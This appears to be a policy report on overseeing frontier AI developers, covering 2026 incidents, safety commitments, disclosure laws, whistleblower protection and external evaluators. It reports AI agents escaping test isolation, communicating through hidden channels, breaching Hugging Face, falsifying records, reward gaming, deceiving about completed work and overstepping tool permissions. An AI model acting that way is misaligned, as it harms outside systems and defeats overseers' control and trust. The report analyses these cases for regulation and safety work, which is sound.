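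The best course is to use both standards. The authority could set a fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, then judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the developer can't produce credible evidence that the risk is under the ceiling, the authority should refuse or restrict the work. For a model whose worst plausible failure is limited, the authority could set a higher ceiling and rely more on ordinary testing.

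### What went wrong in 2026

The year's incidents show how two developers behaved when their systems did something that nobody had asked for.

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several models for internal research. Agents it had meant to isolate found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared service, and the security staff who responded blocked some of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service. The leaders in charge of that response didn't know about the agents' messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

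METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the software would score them. They showed no sign of trying to harm Hugging Face, but they got into its systems and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate.

Anthropic's incidents began earlier and involved less skill. Because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, a company that supplied test environments had left them connected to the internet. Three Claude models that had been told to break into fictional systems as an exercise attacked real ones instead. The oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest model stopped once it had good evidence that its target was real. Anthropic found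 this encouraging but cautioned that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside systems breached | 11 July (Hugging Face) | From April |
| Developer traced the breach to its models | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told those affected | By 21 July | 27 July, reaching two of three |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

By these dates, OpenAI traced the breach in nine days, while Anthropic took at least twelve weeks from the earliest incident. OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, though Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, so some account would have come out anyway. Anthropic found its breaches because it went looking two days after OpenAI's announcement. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the breaches.

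But the table makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because it counts from the breach, about six weeks after staff had seen the first signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report showed that it had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response. In another incident, according to a Reuters report carried in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring, and company officials knew for weeks without making it public.

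OpenAI's published account has been only partly checked. The company let METR see more than a thousand transcripts, but limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July and kept the right to remove confidential details. METR said the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except for what it noted in its report. Its remit did not include the earlier warnings and OpenAI's response, which matter most in judging the organisation.

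On 30 July Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' behaviour. A month later it revised this explanation, saying that the breaches also reflected two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the second account, which is less comfortable for the company. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking outside systems.

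### What the two companies changed

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, isolated its test environments more strictly, and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

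OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so a new kind of failure would be a fairer test. In September an agent got through a gap in the new internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI caught it, and it did far less damage than the July agents, but the gap shows that the first round of repairs was incomplete. OpenAI said in November that it now trains frontier models on clusters with no live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape from them.

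Anthropic built software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. The company asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution. Testers should also tell a model not to use the internet, instead of assuring it that it has no internet access.

Anthropic had been repairing its training process for months. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. By spring its engineers were producing training tasks faster than the company could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as errors, broken instructions or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Even after that, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

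Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that an earlier model had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Simulations can't prove that flawed tasks caused the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they were the only cause. But the result suggests that careless management of training can produce a model that behaves badly, which connects the two halves of reliability. An authority should therefore ask what share of a developer's training tasks reviewers have found faulty, how long those tasks take to fix and who can overrule a warning.

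The authority shouldn't rank developers by the number of incidents they have announced. Anthropic would have had three fewer to announce in July if it hadn't searched 141,006 runs. The authority would have to make each company carry out the same search before comparing these two with Google, Meta or anyone else.

### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company chose its own level, and the commitments had no legal force. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can support these commitments. A safety case would at least require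 a company to write down why it thinks a model's risks are below the level it chose.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three existing company safety frameworks and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The frameworks also let the companies revise them as they learned more, which is reasonable in a young field but allows a company to rewrite a condition before it becomes inconvenient.

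According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk didn't rise.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its reason, which it also gives for staying at the frontier, is that a careful company that stops alone leaves less careful ones ahead. It has instead emphasised public goals. It describes its Frontier Safety Roadmap as a course towards some of its highest priorities in security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

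The company has a point, but the pledge was useful to outsiders because they could check whether Anthropic kept it. They can't easily check whether Anthropic has a "significant" lead, and missing a goal is a less serious breach than breaking a pledge. Anthropic also made the change as the pledge was becoming harder to keep, which is when an authority most wants to know whether a developer will keep its promises.

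### What they did

Both companies then stopped some of their work several times in 2026.

| When | Developer | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, for about a month | Faults were outpacing its checks |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training for several weeks | To contain and monitor its models better |
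| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | An agent had reached a public chatbot |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |

Anthropic also delayed the start of training on new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

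The most informative case is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up a release at a time when Zvi thought Anthropic had the stronger product. But Sam Altman called the decision a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

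A cautious decision is stronger evidence that a developer is reliable when an unreliable developer would probably have decided otherwise. Suppose an authority initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If a reliable developer would withhold a defective product that was going to sell poorly 95% of the time, and an unreliable one would do so 80% of the time, a decision to withhold it should raise the authority's estimate that the developer is reliable only from 50% to 54%. If the product would have sold well, and the figures were 80% and 20%, the same decision should raise the estimate to 80%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is why an authority should look for occasions when caution meant giving up revenue.

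The training pauses are better evidence of reliability. OpenAI says they put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its 2025 framework had allowed it to relax its standards when rivals were careless, and Anthropic had just dropped its pledge, so in 2026 both companies were more cautious than their written policies suggested. But most of the pauses followed an embarrassing failure, and each company decided for itself when to resume. The pauses show that the companies can respond to an accident, but not whether either would stop before one if it had a profitable model ready and a rival close behind.

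A licensing authority could keep a file on each developer that records every promise, the event that was supposed to trigger it, and what the company did when that event happened. The authority should also note when a company weakens a promise, even if the company had the right to do so, and ask what had changed. The most important promises should become conditions of the licence, so that the developer could change them only with the authority's consent. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, conceded in September that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

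## What developers should have to disclose, and to whom

A regulator can compare a developer's promises with its conduct only if it learns about both, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Developers should disclose different things to different people, because some information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a company guards its model weights, for example, would help a thief. The public needs enough information to decide which companies to trust and whether the government is doing its job, while the regulator needs enough to order changes. Researchers whom the regulator approves and binds to secrecy should see enough to find mistakes that a small group of officials would miss.

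| Subject | Public | Regulator | Vetted researchers | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text without security details, and reasons for each change | Everything | Same as the public | Thieves could use the security details |
| Test results | Scores, pass marks, version tested, who tested it | All records, including failed and repeated tests | Test questions and access to the model | Some questions could help attackers, and developers could train models on them |
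| Incidents | Summary once the danger has passed | First report within 72 hours, then the logs | Logs, once the developer has fixed the fault | Early details could help copycats |
| Models used only inside the company | Their existence and general uses | Abilities, test results and what each model can reach, before use begins | Access for tests the regulator requests | The public bears some of the risk, but rivals would learn about future products |
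| Training data | Main sources, and what the developer removed | Full list of sources | A way to search the data | The full list is valuable to rivals; researchers need to check whether test questions were in the data |
| Ownership and governance | Main owners, their votes, and who can stop a release | Contracts with investors and cloud companies | Same as the public | Contracts contain prices and other commercial terms |

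Ownership disclosure rules need to cover voting power as well as shares. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a large private developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A listed company would have to name only those who own at least 50%. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta but owns far less than half the shares, so Meta would not have to name him.

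### Attackers and rivals

Developers object that publication helps attackers and rivals, which is true of some information, such as an unrepaired flaw in a test environment or a recipe for training a better model. But naming the person who can stop a release doesn't help them, and a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities gives an attacker little practical help. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish, and developers could similarly have a limited time to repair the flaws behind an AI incident before publishing them.

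The company usually decides what counts as secret. California's law lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must explain the redactions and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to send the original to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require it to give the regulator an unredacted copy. That rule is better because someone outside the company could then judge whether the redacted passages change the conclusion.

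Giving one office every developer's security plans would also create a new target for theft. Officials could avoid this by reading the most sensitive documents at the developer's premises and leaving them there.

### What the law requires

California passed the first American state law on frontier developers in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when releasing it. Smaller companies must report such matters as the release date, languages and intended uses, but almost nothing about safety. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its tests for catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material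 change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on amendments before signing it. The legislature's version would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without that clause, the law is mainly about disclosure. It does require developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their approach.

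The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They need to publish only summaries of these, and only where that would help manage the risk. Europe's regulator therefore sees more than California's, though the European public may see less. The AI Act itself also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. SB 53 doesn't, but another California law requires developers to post documentation about theirs.

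| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes under it | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Developers above both limits; universities doing research are exempt | Companies that sign; the safety chapter generally applies above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties for large ones |
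| What they publish | Framework and a report on each model | Same, with more detail | Summaries where needed | Framework, a report on each model, and a redacted audit |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets and security details; the company keeps the original | Similar | Sensitive details, but only from the public | Similar to SB 53, but the regulator gets the original |
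| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fines under the AI Act | $1 million per violation per day |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 | In use; the Commission could enforce the Act's duties from 2 August | Not law |

The FRONTIER Act would be weaker than California's SB 53 in one respect. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The federal bill forbids only knowing falsehoods in the report on a model, so an executive could exaggerate a model's safety in an interview without violating it. The July version would also have displaced large parts of the state laws, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, though Trahan's November revision would leave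 the stricter ones in place.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies these laws cover. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers under the California law, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue condition. xAI has since joined SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards that condition. Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law, but neither it nor Google publishes the training compute of its leading models, and SB 53 doesn't require them to. A law based on compute should require every developer near the threshold to disclose its models' training compute, at least to the regulator.

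### What counts as an incident

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. SB 53 covers a loss of control or theft of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in caused neither, as far as anyone has reported. OpenAI might have had to report it under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their records, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that clause applied. The RAISE Act has a faster deadline but uses much the same definition, so it might not have required a report either.

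Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would be enough to require a report within 72 hours. The 72 hours would start when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI made its announcement a day after it traced the break-in to its agents, so it would have met the deadline if the 72 hours had started then. If they had started with the first signs in late May, OpenAI would have been about seven weeks late.

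The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though a company might dispute whether that applies to a model it never put on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, seems to exclude the Hugging Face case, even though Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but the agents came from an unreleased model and escaped from a test.

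A reporting law should cover near misses as well. Since 1976, American pilots have reported theirs to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake. An AI developer that finds its agents talking through a hidden channel should have to report it even if they haven't broken into anything.

California collects reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law lets them choose another reasonable schedule, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the regulator's agreement. Neither requires a summary before internal use begins. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The first annual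 account of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymous totals and similar information.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured developers' openness since 2023. Their index gives a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release.

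The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators using public information. They averaged 37 points, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. The second, in May 2024, scored 14 developers on the same indicators, and the average rose to 58. BigCode, an open research project, scored highest at 85, and the start-up Adept lowest at 33. But this time the researchers had asked developers to submit reports, and each developer revealed, on average, information on about 17 indicators that it had not made public before. Much of the improvement therefore came from the request, which suggests that developers had left unpublished a good deal of information they were willing to share.

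The third edition, in December 2025, scored 13 companies, and the average fell 18 points to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised the indicators and added new ones on how developers acquire data, monitor their models and learn how people use them. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points, so the fall in the average doesn't measure how much less open companies had become.

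The mix of companies had changed as well. Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The average for these six developers fell by 11 points between 2024 and 2025, so part of the overall drop came from the addition of secretive developers and the absence of some open ones. Changing the indicators affects rankings less than scores, so the new indicators alone can't easily explain why Meta fell from first among the six in 2023 to second in 2024 and last in 2025.

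A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, but a company can earn points even for disclosing poor practices. IBM's 95 is also weak evidence that openness wouldn't hurt a frontier developer, because IBM doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic for the most capable model.

### Can an outsider check the conclusion?

In its September 2024 system card for o1-preview, an early version of o1, OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but wouldn't enable novices to create one. The researcher Luca Righetti examined the published tests and found that they didn't clearly support the second claim. The model did at least as well as experts on a test of laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave no expert score for a test of practical know-how. The model did worse than experts at planning how to clone genes, but it lacked tools that the experts could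 use. Because OpenAI had published its scores, Righetti could see that the argument was weak, but he couldn't show that the conclusion was wrong without the missing comparisons.

Safety frameworks give outsiders even less to check. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify which abilities would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores depend on SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain, but it is difficult for outsiders to test whether a company has kept a promise that includes no limit or stopping point.

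Late publication makes checking harder. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, when many people were already using it. SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to publish by the day of release.

A useful system card would give the pass mark the developer set before the test, the exact version of the model it tested, and the tools and time it allowed the model. It would also include scores from people who took the same test. Finally, it would give the number of runs, because readers need that to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

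Some evidence will have to stay private, so vetted researchers need access to the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for outside evaluators. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards may break its terms of use, and without this protection the company could close the researcher's account or sue.

### Employees who report risks

If a company hides an incident, its public record looks the same as that of a company that had none. Employees may be the only people who know about the incident. In 2026, for example, OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the public did that the company's agents had taken over a German website.

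A 2024 case shows how a contract can keep employees quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms in May, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise. An employee who knew of a particular accident would have faced the same choice between speaking and keeping the shares, though Kokotajlo had not reported one.

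SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts or retaliation to stop them from reporting dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. These employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. California's general labour law protects other employees, but only for reporting violations of the law, which now include violations of SB 53.

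Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell the company's directors about reports every quarter, except for any director the report accuses. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

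LawAI identifies several gaps in the law. It leaves out contractors and outside testers, though companies often rely on them to attack their models. To be protected, an employee who sees a danger but no violation must reasonably believe that it could cause 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Few people could estimate that with confidence before calling the attorney general. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, protects contractors and covers significant harm to even one person. California's fine for retaliation is also only $10,000, although an employee can sue for damages.

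SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press, so it wouldn't have covered Kokotajlo's public criticism. Limiting protection to official channels is reasonable for details that could help an attacker, as long as officials act on the reports they receive. LawAI doubts they can, because California's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An employee whose report goes unanswered for a fixed period should be able to take it to a legislative committee, and then to the public with the dangerous details removed.

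Protection also makes fines more effective. Suppose a developer hides an incident for 100 days and has a 10% chance of being caught. At the maximum rate for one violation, its expected fine would be $100,000 under SB 53 and $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, which counts each day separately. If safe reporting raised that chance to 50%, the expected fines would be $500,000 and $50 million.

Yet the July version of the FRONTIER Act seems to omit the June draft's whistleblower protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the protection in the draft, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan doesn't mention any in its summary of the bill. Representative Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025 without a vote on its text. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*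 (2026) announces a broader bill that would protect current and former employees of companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which include most commercial AI developers.

### Paperwork or safety

Even honest disclosure may produce more documents without making anyone safer. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and an influential study credited the grades with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Later researchers with better data found no such effect and traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. Nobody has tested whether SB 53, in force for less than a year, reduces AI accidents.

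The law also gives developers a reason to write vague safety frameworks. It fines a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it, so a company that promises less is less likely to be fined. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the incentive to be vague by having the regulator set minimum requirements.

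Disclosure is more useful when the recipient can act on it. A customer may not understand a system card, but an insurer could raise the developer's premium after reading one, and a court could compare it with the company's internal emails. A licensing authority could refuse permission if the evidence is missing. Officials should also stop requiring reports that nobody uses, because filling in forms leaves safety staff less time to look for faults.

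## Who should examine the developer

Developers write their own safety cases, system cards and incident reports, so a government has to decide who checks them. It could use its own staff or make developers hire private auditors to check that the developers follow their own safety frameworks. It could also license an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether a framework is good enough. Outside evaluators can also work inside the company for months and watch how it trains its models.

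| | Government body | Compliance auditor | Licensed IVO | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the law compels; today, what companies offer | Records, systems and staff, under the developer's security rules | The same, with narrower limits on those rules | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Expertise | Strong on weapons and hacking; struggles to match industry pay | Must have experience with specialists in frontier safety | The regulator checks staff and methods before it grants a licence | Among the best available, but very few people |
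| Speed | Depends on staffing and on when it gets the model | Once a year | At least every six months; 72 hours in an emergency | Can follow training as it happens |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The developer | Presumably the developer | Donors or the developer |
| Who can dismiss it | Politicians | The developer | The bill doesn't specify; the regulator can revoke its licence | The developer |

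The columns for auditors and IVOs follow the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Congress has not passed the bill, so no IVO has a federal licence yet.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The bill would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would report any material departures and assess whether senior staff had enough power to enforce the framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would need relevant experience but not a licence.

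The largest developers would need an IVO as well, and its job would be harder than the auditor's. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review 1% of an agent's test runs. An auditor can pass the developer after confirming that staff reviewed 1%, but an IVO has to decide whether 1% is enough. If Anthropic had searched a random 1% of its 141,006 test runs instead of all of them, it would have had a 94% chance of missing all six break-ins.

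Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this arrangement because Congress doesn't have to write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. The drawback is that private bodies would make many of the decisions about how much protection is enough.

### How an IVO would work

The U.S. House bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing the tests it would run, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them, and how it would keep up with new technology. The plan would also list any subcontractors and the staff's qualifications.

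Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown that it was independent of the AI industry. Applicants would have to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill doesn't define independence, so the Under Secretary would have to decide, for example, whether an organisation that accepts free use of a company's models counts as independent.

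A very large developer would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence. Even if that happened on the day the rules came out, the developer could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one.

The IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems, including models that the developer used only internally. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit in its report. It would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations. The IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps were adequate.

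If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill is weak on less urgent faults, because it would fine a developer for failing to answer the IVO's recommendations but not for rejecting them. The Under Secretary's rules would have to specify when a developer must make corrections.

An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it failed to follow the plan in a way that impaired its work, if it neglected its legal duties, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified fell below the required standard, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

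That exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news. It could also encourage it to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, so the Under Secretary would have to watch for reports that buried a serious fault among trivial ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

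In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that those at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Anthropic has so far come closer to providing such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly.

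Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

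Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they can see more than the two sides first agreed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although one of those models caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

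Employees can tell an examiner where to look, but OpenAI restricts these conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

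A developer's employees may also be afraid to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but the dismissals may still discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

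OpenAI's pilots have only just begun, so the best evidence of what invited reviewers can do comes from an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and wording. METR also thought the argument overlooked ways AI research might speed up substantially. The review shows that an invited reviewer can publicly contradict the company that invited it, but nothing obliged Anthropic to act on the findings.

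### Public examiners

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to undergo tests run by the US Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department has relevant expertise. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, and its staff have helped Anthropic build software that detects dangerous questions about those weapons.

The department also has a conflict of interest, because it works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to use AI in its own research. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 after critics complained that promotion was weakening safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the promotional work later passed to the Department of Energy. An examiner that does both jobs is more likely to end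 up serving the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. Government inspectors who hope for a well-paid job at a developer create the same danger.

Congress has not passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has also called for mandatory government review, but federal testing still depends on the companies' cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models before release with a testing centre in the Commerce Department. In 2025 the centre's staff found flaws that could let an attacker take over computers used by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. But testing tied to releases would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

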